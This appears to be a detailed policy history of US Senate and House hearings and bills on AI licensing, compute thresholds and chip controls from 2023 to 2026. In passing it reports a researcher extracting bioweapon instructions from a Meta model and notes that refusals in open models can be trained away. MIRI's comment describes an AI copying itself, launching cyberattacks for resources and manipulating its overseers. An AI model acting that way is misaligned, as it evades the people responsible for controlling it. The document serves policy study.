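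Nobody on the panel opposed Matheny. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir said he would welcome regulation, but put more weight on having the military use AI and try to break it. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, agreed that security should come before deployment this time. He was less hopeful about keeping models secret, which he said would delay the spread of the knowledge but not prevent it, and he saw data as the advantage the United States could keep. He also thought regulation was necessary because technical controls that would stop the misuse Matheny feared were so hard to put in place. That difficulty gives little reason to expect much from a control on a chip.

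Manchin asked the three witnesses to form a small team and send the subcommittee ideas within 30 or 60 days, so members could start thinking about legislation. Experts and industry figures had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Mike Rounds, the senior Republican, who later helped lead the Senate's AI working group, thought the greater risk was that rival powers would use a pause to leap ahead.

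All three witnesses agreed with him. Matheny said that a verifiable international pause would be nearly impossible to arrange, and that the chip export controls could at least delay China's access to high-performance computing. The one good argument he saw for a pause was that American developers needed time to improve their cybersecurity. He therefore favored continuing to build while adding reporting, security requirements and, eventually, licenses. At the end of the hearing, he compared AI systems to co-pilots in training, who would need a licensing regime before anyone could trust them with a pilot's license.

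### Altman, House Science and Amodei

On 16 May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee that a new agency should license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. He said that the amount of compute would be the easiest test for whether a license was needed, but that the threshold would have to change over time and might have to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a test based on what a model can do, such as helping someone create a new biological agent, but accepted that this would be harder to write.

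Altman tied licensing to compute as a practical choice, though he did not consider it the best one. Under a capability threshold, a developer might not know whether it needs a license until it has built the model, unless the regulator accepts forecasts.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with him at the same hearing. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and to build on existing regulators. On that view, a large training run isn't in itself a reason for government to step in, and a hiring tool built on a small model could need strict rules.

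House members took a different approach to compute on 22 June. At the start of the hearing, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Frank Lucas, chairman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, asked how Congress could support innovation that served the national interest and called for proper safeguards "without overregulation". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, thought regulation might be necessary, but her concern about compute was scarcity. She said only large companies and the best-equipped institutions had enough computing power and training data, which made it harder to train an AI workforce.

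Matheny testified again in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and again listed controls embedded in AI chips as a research moonshot. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sat on the same panel, along with an investor, an AI ethics researcher and the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Matheny's proposal suited the committee's interest in research. Funding research into whether a chip could enforce a rule does not oblige anyone to buy or sell such a chip. It also fits with Lofgren's wish for more public investment, whereas a limit on who may use large clusters would conflict with it.

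The Judiciary subcommittee returned to the subject of hardware on 25 July, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, first recommended securing the AI supply chain. He said this chain ran from chipmaking equipment through chips to the models on a company's servers. He wanted to preserve the American lead and keep the technology from people who would misuse it, and he warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. He also asked for a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models.

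The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified beside Amodei and likewise favored much stronger oversight. Amodei's supply-chain recommendation overlapped with Matheny's, but it did not depend on a chip that could check its owner's behavior. Export controls and well-guarded servers could satisfy most of it.

### Nvidia's case against a chokepoint

William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from chip rules, testified before the same subcommittee on 12 September alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The subcommittee's two leaders had published a licensing framework four days earlier. Smith supported licensing for advanced models where the risk was high. Dally accepted that some high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing or certification, but he tied these requirements to the service and its use.

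Dally argued that no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint in AI development. American hardware might be the most efficient and the easiest to use, he said, but developers abroad had other workable choices. Other countries were already building AI systems, with or without American parts, and would sell them around the world. Researchers had published the algorithms, many of the tools and models were open, and anyone could send software across a border in moments. Rules for safe AI would therefore work only if many countries cooperated. He also dismissed uncontrollable general AI, the fear behind much of the licensing debate, as science fiction, because people would always decide how much power to give a model.

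A serious objection to chip-level rules is that they could push foreign buyers toward other suppliers. If Congress required every American AI chip to carry an operating license that officials in Washington could decline to renew, a foreign cloud company would have a new reason to buy from a competitor, even if the competitor's chip were slower and used more electricity. If the company switched, the United States would lose both the sale and the control. The security requirement would also help fund the competitor's research by guaranteeing it some customers.

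The objection also applies to compute thresholds, though less directly. A developer can train a model below the threshold, or outside the country that set it, and then publish the model. Other people can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. If the harm comes from using the model, a rule about the size of the training cluster applies too early and to too few people. Dally's alternative, regulating medical or financial services that use AI, would cover those services wherever the developer trained the model.

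How strong this is depends on how good the substitutes are. A week later, Gregory Allen, who directed the AI center at CSIS, took a different view of the market in *Advanced Technology*, his written testimony for another Senate subcommittee (Allen 2023). He wrote that the United States and its allies had a significant edge in AI hardware, and that China's most direct path to progress was to keep using American chips. Chinese buyers were evading the export controls, often successfully, which they would have had little reason to do if a domestic chip worked as well.

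But Allen also gave the senators an example that supports Dally's case. YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, had reportedly assigned 800 people full time for more than two years to replacing American technology. A large enough market can eventually produce the substitutes it now lacks. Dally was probably too quick to say that there was no chokepoint in 2023, but his warning that controls weaken a chokepoint over time is harder to dismiss.

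His argument also applies much less to reporting requirements. The government can ask a company about a large cluster it runs in Virginia whether or not China makes good chips. The argument also applies less to a rule requiring American cloud providers to know their customers, although such a rule might lead some customers to prefer a foreign provider.

### Hassan's safe hardware and Murdick's doubt

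On 19 September, Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the emerging-threats subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, proposed going further than any of the witnesses had. In the committee's transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), she said that Congress should look at ways to make developers design AI more safely, and that in time it should "require all AI hardware to be restricted to running only fundamentally safe systems". A Senate bill cited the hearing in December 2024.

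Hassan used "fundamentally safe" to mean AI that criminals could not easily abuse and that could not easily behave in unexpected ways that harmed the public. She wanted protections built into the hardware because she did not think the values an AI system learned in training were enough. At a closed Senate forum the week before, a researcher had described getting instructions for a biological weapon out of a Meta model with $800 and a few hours' work, and Hassan asked the witnesses about it. If software safeguards can be removed that easily, her interest in hardware protections is understandable.

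Murdick supported federal research but doubted the hardware proposal. He said that, to his knowledge, "today there is no clear direction of how that could even be implemented". It might not be impossible, he said, but someone would first have to answer some basic research questions. He suggested licensing people to use certain models once they have learned when to trust the system, much as states license drivers. This was something the government already knew how to do, he said.

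His doubt was well placed. Matheny's chip would have needed to recognize a large training run and check for some security safeguard, while Hassan's would have needed to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which no one could yet do reliably even with full access to the model. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and former White House official on the same panel, testified that the sciences of explaining AI behavior and testing for dangerous capabilities were still in their infancy. A chip can check that an approved authority has signed a piece of software, but it is harder for the authority to know what to sign.

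### Alstott's stages and the senators' doubts

Alstott proposed oversight of the hardware, the training run and the release. His reason was that once a developer publishes a whole model online, no one can stop it from spreading, so a government that waits until then has waited too long. Three of his six recommendations bore on compute:

1. Owners of large clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would have to report them to the government, secure them against attack and vet anyone running a very large computation on them.
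2. Companies making powerful models would have to protect them from theft during and after training. The duty could begin with models several times larger than any that existed, and would cover those handling the hardware as well as those handling the code.
3. An independent assessor would examine each of these frontier projects before training, at regular intervals during it and just before deployment. If the assessor found the AI insufficiently safe, the government could hold up further development or release.

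He compared the third measure to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He argued that companies would also benefit, because they would find safety problems while those problems were still cheap to fix. The other recommendations were a protected way for companies to share safety problems, and checks on companies and machines that make synthetic DNA.

His cluster threshold of ten thousand H100s was ten times Matheny's, but about a tenth of the computing capacity set in the executive order President Biden signed six weeks later. Running at 40% of full speed, a cluster that size would need nearly ten months to perform 10^26 operations.

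| | Matheny, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | More than 1,000 AI chips | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips, as an example | 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers |
| Training run or model | More than 10^27 bit operations, or 100 billion parameters | Several times larger than any existing model | More than 10^26 operations |
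| Main duty | Report to the government | Report and secure clusters, protect models, undergo assessment before, during and after training | Report to the government |

Allen's written testimony reached a similar conclusion. He thought existing regulators could handle AI in a bank or an aircraft, but that general-purpose systems, which gave advice on everything from medicine to military strategy, did not fit any one agency. He recommended a licensing regime for the most advanced models and a know-your-customer rule for the cloud companies supporting them, but gave no compute threshold for either. He had just hired staff to work out a detailed proposal for a new federal body, and did not want to offer the senators one before it was ready.

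Alstott said that AI could already help someone plan a biological attack, though he added under questioning that RAND's experiment comparing teams with and without AI was unfinished. Murdick replied that the information barrier was already extremely low, and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, were probably a higher priority. He favored starting with mandatory and voluntary reports of harm, existing agencies and better auditing, and building up any new organization slowly. If he was right about biology, a rule on large clusters would address a smaller part of the danger than Alstott supposed.

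Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. He raised chip tracking before any witness did, saying some people had suggested monitoring where powerful chips were, who made them and where they went, and restricting where they could go. He said he didn't know whether that was realistic.

He worried more about whether Congress could write the rules at all. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of the recommendations, and that even this was perhaps an overstatement. He saw only a remote chance that senators could work out the stages of AI development and draft a bill around them. A company with this problem would put someone in charge and let that person hire experts, he said, and he asked which part of government should do it. Alstott suggested an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce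 Department (particularly BIS) or the Energy Department. He said that whichever agency Congress chose would need the power to block an AI's release.

In an exchange about government data, Allen said that officials needed flexibility. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, answered that the idea of "bureaucratic flexibility" made his hair stand on end. He wanted the statute to say what was off limits. Compute thresholds raise the same disagreement. A threshold of 10^26 operations written into statute may be wrong in a few years, but letting an agency revise it would also let the agency decide whom the law covers.

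Romney also objected to Allen's suggestion that American software companies be required to leave detectable flaws in deepfake videos, which are realistic forgeries. He pointed out that China, Russia and Iran would soon make their own. Allen conceded the point for foreign intelligence services but said the rule would still stop amateurs. A similar argument can be made for chip controls. Controls on large clusters may not hold back a rival government for long, but they could greatly hinder a criminal group that has to rent its computing.

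### Checking exports after the sale

Allen was more concerned about whether anyone could enforce the existing chip rules. He told the subcommittee that BIS had only 300 people, fewer than half the number YMTC had reportedly assigned to getting around American technology, and that its budget was set to fall after inflation. Chipmaking machines were comparatively easy to control because they were large, expensive and few, but chips were much easier to smuggle.

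Hassan's subcommittee held a hearing on this subject on 10 April 2024. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2025), Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official at BIS, described the end-use check, the agency's main way of following goods after they leave the country. Officials confirm that the buyer named on the paperwork has the product and is using it as promised. BIS had carried out a record number of these checks the year before, more than 1,500 in over 60 countries. Most concerned Chinese, Russian or Iranian purchases or suspicious routes through third countries.

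Those 1,500 checks covered every kind of product that BIS controls. CNAS's proposed sampling program would have needed about 460 inspections a year for AI chips alone to detect smuggling on the scale of 10,000 chips. Kurland's opening statement focused on prosecutions, cooperation with allies and penalties, including $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate for supplying the Chinese company Huawei. He had 200 agents and analysts for all of this work. In the statement, he did not ask for a chip registry or for chips that could report their own location.

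## The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Judiciary subcommittee where Altman had called for licensing in May. On 8 September 2023 they published a one-page plan, the "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". It covers licensing, legal liability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy.

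### Who would have needed a license

Under the text published by Senator Blumenthal's office, a company would have to register with an independent oversight body if it developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules.

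The senators referred to both registering, in which a company tells the government what it is doing, and licensing, in which it must wait for permission. The conditions and audits suggest that they meant licensing, but they did not specify what a company without a license would be forbidden to do. Since the conditions include testing before deployment, a developer might need a license only to release a model, not to train it. The phrase "companies developing" could equally mean that it needs one before training.

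The framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a "sophisticated" model but sets no compute threshold or other number for deciding which models need a license. GPT-4 might qualify because of its training compute, which OpenAI had not published, its test scores, or the unusually wide range of tasks it could handle. Someone would have to decide which of these mattered and how far below GPT-4 a model could fall and still count as sophisticated. Congress could settle this in the statute or leave it to the oversight body, which could issue a general rule or judge models one at a time.

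That choice affects when a developer learns whether it needs a license. Under a compute threshold, a company would know before it rented any chips. Under Altman's preferred test, which is based on what the model can do, it might not know until training was over. That delay would be tolerable if the license were only for release, but if the license were for development, the company could discover that it had already broken the law.

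A company could not have followed the clause as it stood, but its loose definition did have some advantages. A developer couldn't avoid it by stopping just short of a compute threshold, and a model wouldn't fall outside the law because a better algorithm let it match GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation. A threshold also wouldn't have worked for high-risk uses, because a facial recognition system can do serious damage with very little training compute. The senators had in effect combined Altman's position, which was to license the most powerful models, with Montgomery's, which was to regulate risky uses, and only Altman's was suited to a compute threshold.

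### Exports, and nothing at home

Hardware appears only in the framework's national security section. The senators wanted Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models, "hardware and related equipment" to China, Russia and other adversary nations, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations. BIS had already been restricting chip exports to China for eleven months. The framework mostly proposed broader restrictions, covering trained models as well as chips, and countries engaged in such violations whether or not they were adversaries.

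Inside the United States, the framework would have placed no duty on anyone who sells chips, owns a cluster or rents out computing time. Matheny had suggested reports on clusters and checks on customers to another Senate subcommittee in April, but the framework includes neither. It also leaves open whether renting H100s from an American cloud provider to a Chinese company would count as a "transfer" of hardware. The Congressional Research Service described such rentals as a gap that same month.

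Leaving out the cloud companies would also have made the licensing system harder to enforce. The oversight body can audit companies that seek licenses, but that power doesn't help it find a company that never applied. A cloud provider can see a very large training run on its own machines and could report it.

### What two policy groups wanted to add

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the advocacy group that later published a model bill, supported the licensing plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It told the senators that legislative text would need specific criteria, and proposed several thresholds, any one of which would make a system high-risk. The oversight body would adjust the thresholds as algorithms improved. One model for this was "effective compute", which the AI developer Anthropic used in its safety policy. This measure adjusts the number of operations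 for how much capability they produce. If a new algorithm halved the operations needed for a given result, 5 × 10^25 operations with it would count as 10^26.

CAIP also wanted a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or demand forecasting. The exemption was needed largely because CAIP's approach used compute thresholds, which a very large fraud-detection model could exceed. The senators' wording would probably not have covered such a model unless its use was high-risk, because it is not general-purpose.

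CAIP's largest addition was a requirement that everyone who traded in high-performance AI chips report transfers of ownership, so that the government could keep a registry and know who was able to train powerful models. CAIP credited RAND with the idea of tracking these chips. CNAS published its own registry proposal on the same day, 24 October 2023, but only for exported chips. CAIP set no such limit, and its registry would have to include sales within the United States to show who could train a powerful model. CAIP also asked for more money for BIS to stop smuggling. It ended by urging Congress to pass the framework into law, though there was no legal text to vote on yet.

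Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was more reserved. In its response, it quoted its director's June testimony that the country might need a new agency to license AI software, but said Congress first had to define the harms that licensed companies should prevent. It offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of cases in which AI systems have caused harm. It was also studying market incentives and liability law as ways to make companies careful.

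Such a catalog would help a regulator write conditions for facial recognition, which has already caused problems. It would help less with CAIP's main worry, a model more capable than any yet built. CSET proposed no compute threshold and no duty on chip sellers. On national security, it pointed to its research on export controls and to skilled immigration and training as ways for the United States to move faster.

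### The case against licensing

The most common objection to licensing AI developers is that it protects large companies. Testing, audits and legal work cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they came to $5 million per model, a developer spending $70 million on computing, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate for a training run of 10^26 operations, would pay about 7% more. A startup that could train a comparable model for $5 million would see its costs double. It would also have to wait for its license while established competitors kept selling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a strong and positive step", which a critic could take as a sign that the largest companies expected to cope.

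The framework's definition would have covered an efficient startup as well as Microsoft, and its clause on high-risk uses would have covered many small firms that never train a large model. Supporters of licensing can make a good case that a high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone who couldn't afford to comply, but the framework had no such threshold.

Licensing can also entrench large firms through the regulator. Officials may come to depend on the companies they license for information, and later for jobs, and an established company has an incentive to recommend rules that a newcomer can't meet. Blumenthal and Hawley expected this and called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Such rules can stop an official from holding shares in a company or leaving to work for it, but they do much less to reduce the regulator's dependence on companies for expertise, because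 in 2023 most of the people who knew how to test frontier models worked for the companies that built them.

Hawley was still worried about this three years later. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, after several AI executives had called for regulation, he rejected proposals that he said would let their companies help write the rules and exempt them from antitrust law. He wanted to make companies pay for the damage instead. He then announced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack and they failed to include reasonable safeguards.

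The 2023 framework included both licensing and liability. Liability is easier on small firms because they need no permission in advance, and it doesn't require a definition of a frontier model. But courts act after the harm is done, and a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted both licensing and liability, with developers liable regardless of fault once a model had caused more than $100 million in damage.

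The framework is also hard to apply to open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because several of its conditions assume that the developer keeps control of the model after release. A company can watch for misuse, report incidents and withdraw the model when it runs on the company's own servers, but it can't do this for copies on other people's computers. If the oversight body required continuing control, it would in practice ban open release. Anyone who modified a published model might also count as "developing" one, including a university laboratory with a few chips. Since startups and researchers rely on open models to avoid depending on a few large suppliers, a heavy burden on these models would strengthen the first objection.

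Publication is irreversible, which is a reason to examine an open model more closely before its release, as Alstott argued to Hassan's subcommittee eleven days after the framework appeared. A license could require tests and a security review before publication without imposing later duties that the developer couldn't carry out. CAIP suggested roughly this approach. The licensing body would ask which parts of a model a company meant to share and with whom, as Hawley and Blumenthal had asked Meta after one of its models leaked online.

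A compute threshold doesn't settle this dispute, because a company as large as Meta can train an open model above any threshold Congress is likely to choose. The framework does not mention open models.

### The 2025 bill

No bill in the 118th Congress appears to have turned the licensing plan into legal text. Blumenthal's target date, the end of 2023, passed, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), based on a copy collected in September 2024, still lists the framework as proposed.

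On 29 September 2025, in the next Congress, the two senators introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which does have a compute threshold. It covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. This matches the main threshold in Executive Order 14110, but the bill omits the order's lower threshold for biological models. GPT-4, the senators' own example in 2023, is probably outside the bill, since BIS thought in 2024 that few if any models in use had passed 10^26 operations.

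Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which must pass both chambers and go to the President like any other law. Lankford disliked giving officials flexibility and would presumably have approved of this procedure. CAIP had wanted the regulator to adjust thresholds as algorithms improved, but the procedure makes that about as hard as passing a new statute.

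A developer can now tell in advance whether it is covered, and its duties can begin when it takes steps to start a training run. But the bill also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A small company that adapted a very large open model could therefore be covered even if it spent only a few thousand dollars on computing, despite the usual assurance that only rich companies cross the threshold.

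The bill would require developers to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill counts releasing an open model as deployment, an issue the framework did not address, but excludes a company's internal use of a model.

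This is close to licensing, but the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because of its demands for information and its penalties, and predicts that it would grow into active regulation. The bill gives some grounds for that prediction, since it would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including licensing requirements and "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage" and cloud computing. The bill thus leaves the domestic hardware rules missing in 2023 for the department to propose, and still places no duty on chip sellers or cloud firms as such.

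The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, is closer to the original idea. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would examine covered models for up to 60 days, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, which partly addresses the complaint about delay.

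S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists that referral as the bill's latest action. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on that committee, became a cosponsor in March. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition could still stop it. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled no action on AI before the election recess and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

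By then, other bills had better prospects than S. 2938. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only a rival Senate bill, which Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were still preparing, had a chance of passing before 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) does not mention S. 2938 in its discussion of frontier models. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027.

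## The Romney group's framework and the bill it became

At the September 2023 hearing on threats to national security, Mitt Romney saw only a remote chance that senators could draft a bill around the stages of AI development. Seven months later, he proposed rules for three of those stages: hardware supply, training and release. He and senators Jack Reed (D-RI), Jerry Moran (R-KS) and Angus King (I-ME) set them out in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 16 April, with a two-page framework attached. On 19 December, the four turned the framework into a bill, S. 5616, joined by Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the 2023 hearing.

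The framework and the bill have the same purpose and compute threshold. But in the months between them, the senators dropped most of the provisions through which the government would have learned about a training run before it ended.

The senators' letter mentions disinformation, fraud and bias, but their framework deals only with AI help in making biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They cited Jeff Alstott's testimony to Hassan's subcommittee and quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told another committee that a small group working in secret with powerful AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathered it all for people with no expertise.

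### Which models the framework covered

A model would have come under the framework only if it met both parts of a test:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
2. It is either general-purpose, meaning broadly capable and able to do a variety of tasks, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The senators took their compute threshold from Executive Order 14110 and wanted regular reviews of it. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed". That September, BIS estimated that virtually no model in use had passed the threshold, which supports this description.

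The second part of the test would have exempted a huge model built to detect fraud, for which the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had wanted a fast-track exemption. It would have done much less about the dangerous specialties it names, because a specialized model would still have needed more than 10^26 training operations to be covered. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been at ten times the executive order's separate threshold for biological data but only 1% of the framework's. Since such models are usually small, the clause on specialized models might have covered none of them, even though the proposal was so concerned with biological weapons.

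### Duties at sale, training and release

The framework's hardware provisions would have required companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing for AI development to report large purchases or large use to an oversight body. These companies would also have had to know and vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons", which emphasizes foreign customers but includes American ones. Unlike the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, this one would therefore have placed duties on chip sellers and cloud firms inside the United States.

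The senators suggested that "large" might mean the level in the executive order. If they meant its threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, a single sale would have to include about 101,000 H100s to count as large. A buyer could order 60,000 from each of two sellers and have enough for a reportable cluster, but neither seller would have to report the sale. Legislation would have needed a way to add up purchases by the same buyer, or a much lower threshold. CAIP's registry avoids this problem because it records every transfer of a high-performance chip.

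Developers would have had to notify the oversight body before starting to train a frontier model. The government could not have used this requirement to refuse permission, but early notice would still have helped officials prepare tests. A cluster at the order's threshold can reach 10^26 operations in about a month, and officials who first hear of a model when it is finished have little time to prepare. During development, companies would also have had to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft.

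The framework required a license only at release, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had left open whether a company would need one to train a model or only to release it. An evaluation would check whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, and the license would then limit how widely the developer could share it. A low-risk model could get a license for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form.

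With these tiers, licensing would not amount to a ban on open models. The difficult case is a model that can do something dangerous but has been trained to refuse. It might be safe enough on the company's own servers, but anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals with further training.

The senators offered four candidates for the oversight body:

- An interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American companies for security risks.
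- The Commerce Department, which already had BIS and the standards agency NIST.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified information.
- A new agency.

Alstott had suggested the last three to Romney at the hearing. In every version, the body would combine AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, some on loan from other departments.

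### What the framework's critics and supporters wanted

The senators asked for comments by 17 May, and the trade association AdvaMed (2024) wrote to them that day on behalf of companies that make MRI machines, CT scanners and other medical imaging equipment. AdvaMed supported the framework because it covered only frontier models, and asked the senators to keep it that way. It argued that medical devices had used machine learning for years without posing the same level of risk.

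AdvaMed's members would have had no duties under the framework, so their approval is little evidence of whether the rules were workable for the companies they covered. The high compute threshold did have a political advantage, because it gave device makers a reason to write in favor of the proposal when rules on "AI" in general would have worried every industry that uses it.

IBM opposed licensing, the framework's central idea. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Chris Padilla, who ran the company's government affairs, told reporters that the country didn't need a licensing regime and that courts should hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. He also argued that many outside developers examining an open model would find its dangers more reliably than one company examining its own product. His remarks were about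 licensing in general, but they apply directly to the framework.

Outside examination finds flaws, but it can't help much if the flaw is that the model gives good instructions for a weapon, because the people who find that flaw include some who want to use it. Liability also applies only after harm occurs, and Paul Scharre of CNAS, whom Roll Call also quoted, thought waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly make regulation too late.

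The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, had a different complaint. MIRI (2024) called the framework an excellent first step but objected that it covered only misuse. All four of the framework's risks involve a person who wants to do harm. MIRI was also worried about what it called risks from model autonomy, where a model causes harm that nobody intends, for example by launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying itself to another computer or manipulating the people in charge of it. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already had voluntary commitments to test for these risks.

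The criticism also affects when tests should take place. People can misuse a model only after they get access to it, so testing for misuse before release is reasonable, but an autonomous model could cause trouble during training or internal use. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations during development as well, and for security standards designed to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. It admitted that nobody yet knew how to measure the full range of a model's abilities and that autonomy was harder to test than misuse. A mandatory autonomy test might therefore give false reassurance, though the weapons tests the senators did want carry the same risk to a lesser degree.

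MIRI made two further points that apply even if misuse is the only concern. It argued that evaluators should treat an open model as though it had no safety training, because that training is quick and cheap to undo. Under the framework's tiers, this would mean judging a model intended for open release by what it can do, including anything it normally refuses to do. MIRI also wanted outside audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework".

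Last, MIRI asked that the regulator be able to lower the compute threshold quickly and eventually replace it with tests of capability. MIRI estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in April 2024 would need about 5 × 10^25 by December and 1.25 × 10^25 by April 2026, well below the threshold.

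This conflicts with the senators' promise to cover "only the very largest and most advanced models". A threshold meant to capture a fixed level of dangerous capability has to fall over time, covering more and smaller developers each year, while one meant to cover only the leaders has to rise as they build larger models. The framework called for regular review but did not choose between these aims, so officials could follow it faithfully and either raise or lower the threshold.

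### Who and what S. 5616 covered

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including BIS and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for at least a year, which preserves part of the framework's interagency option. The bill authorizes $50 million and lets the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay.

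The bill's definition of a frontier model keeps the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations. It still covers both general-purpose models and those specialized for certain fields, and it adds radioactive materials to those fields. It adds a third condition, that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". An American company that trained a model in Texas and offered it only in Asia could therefore fall outside the definition.

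The new condition also causes a problem domestically. A model in training is not yet accessible to users, unless the developer's own staff count. Read literally, the bill would make a model a covered model only at release, although its main duties apply before then. A court would probably avoid that reading, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. Still, a company facing a fine for poor security during training would have a decent argument that its model was not yet covered. Replacing "is accessible" with "will be accessible" would have removed that argument.

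The definition of a developer also includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. A small company that fine-tuned a very large open model would therefore have to meet security standards meant to protect model parameters that anyone could already download. The senators stated elsewhere in the bill that new requirements should not keep out new entrants, but they wrote no exemption for this case.

The office also could not change the threshold. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend to Congress any changes to the definition, based on what models could do, and Congress would have to pass another law to adopt them. MIRI had asked for the opposite. By MIRI's estimate, the compute needed to match a given model had halved in the eight months between the framework and the bill, but the bill kept the same threshold.

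The bill identifies chips by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes BIS uses to sort goods. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. This is better than writing a speed into the statute, because BIS engineers maintain the categories and sellers already have to classify what they export. The bill leaves unclear whether later changes to the categories would apply.

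The senators also included chips under 3A001 and computers under 4A003, presumably because some AI hardware falls under those codes. But 3A001 is an older and much broader category that includes radiation-hardened chips for spacecraft and certain analog-to-digital converters. Companies selling these abroad would have had to follow customer rules written for AI.

### A register that depends on how one counts

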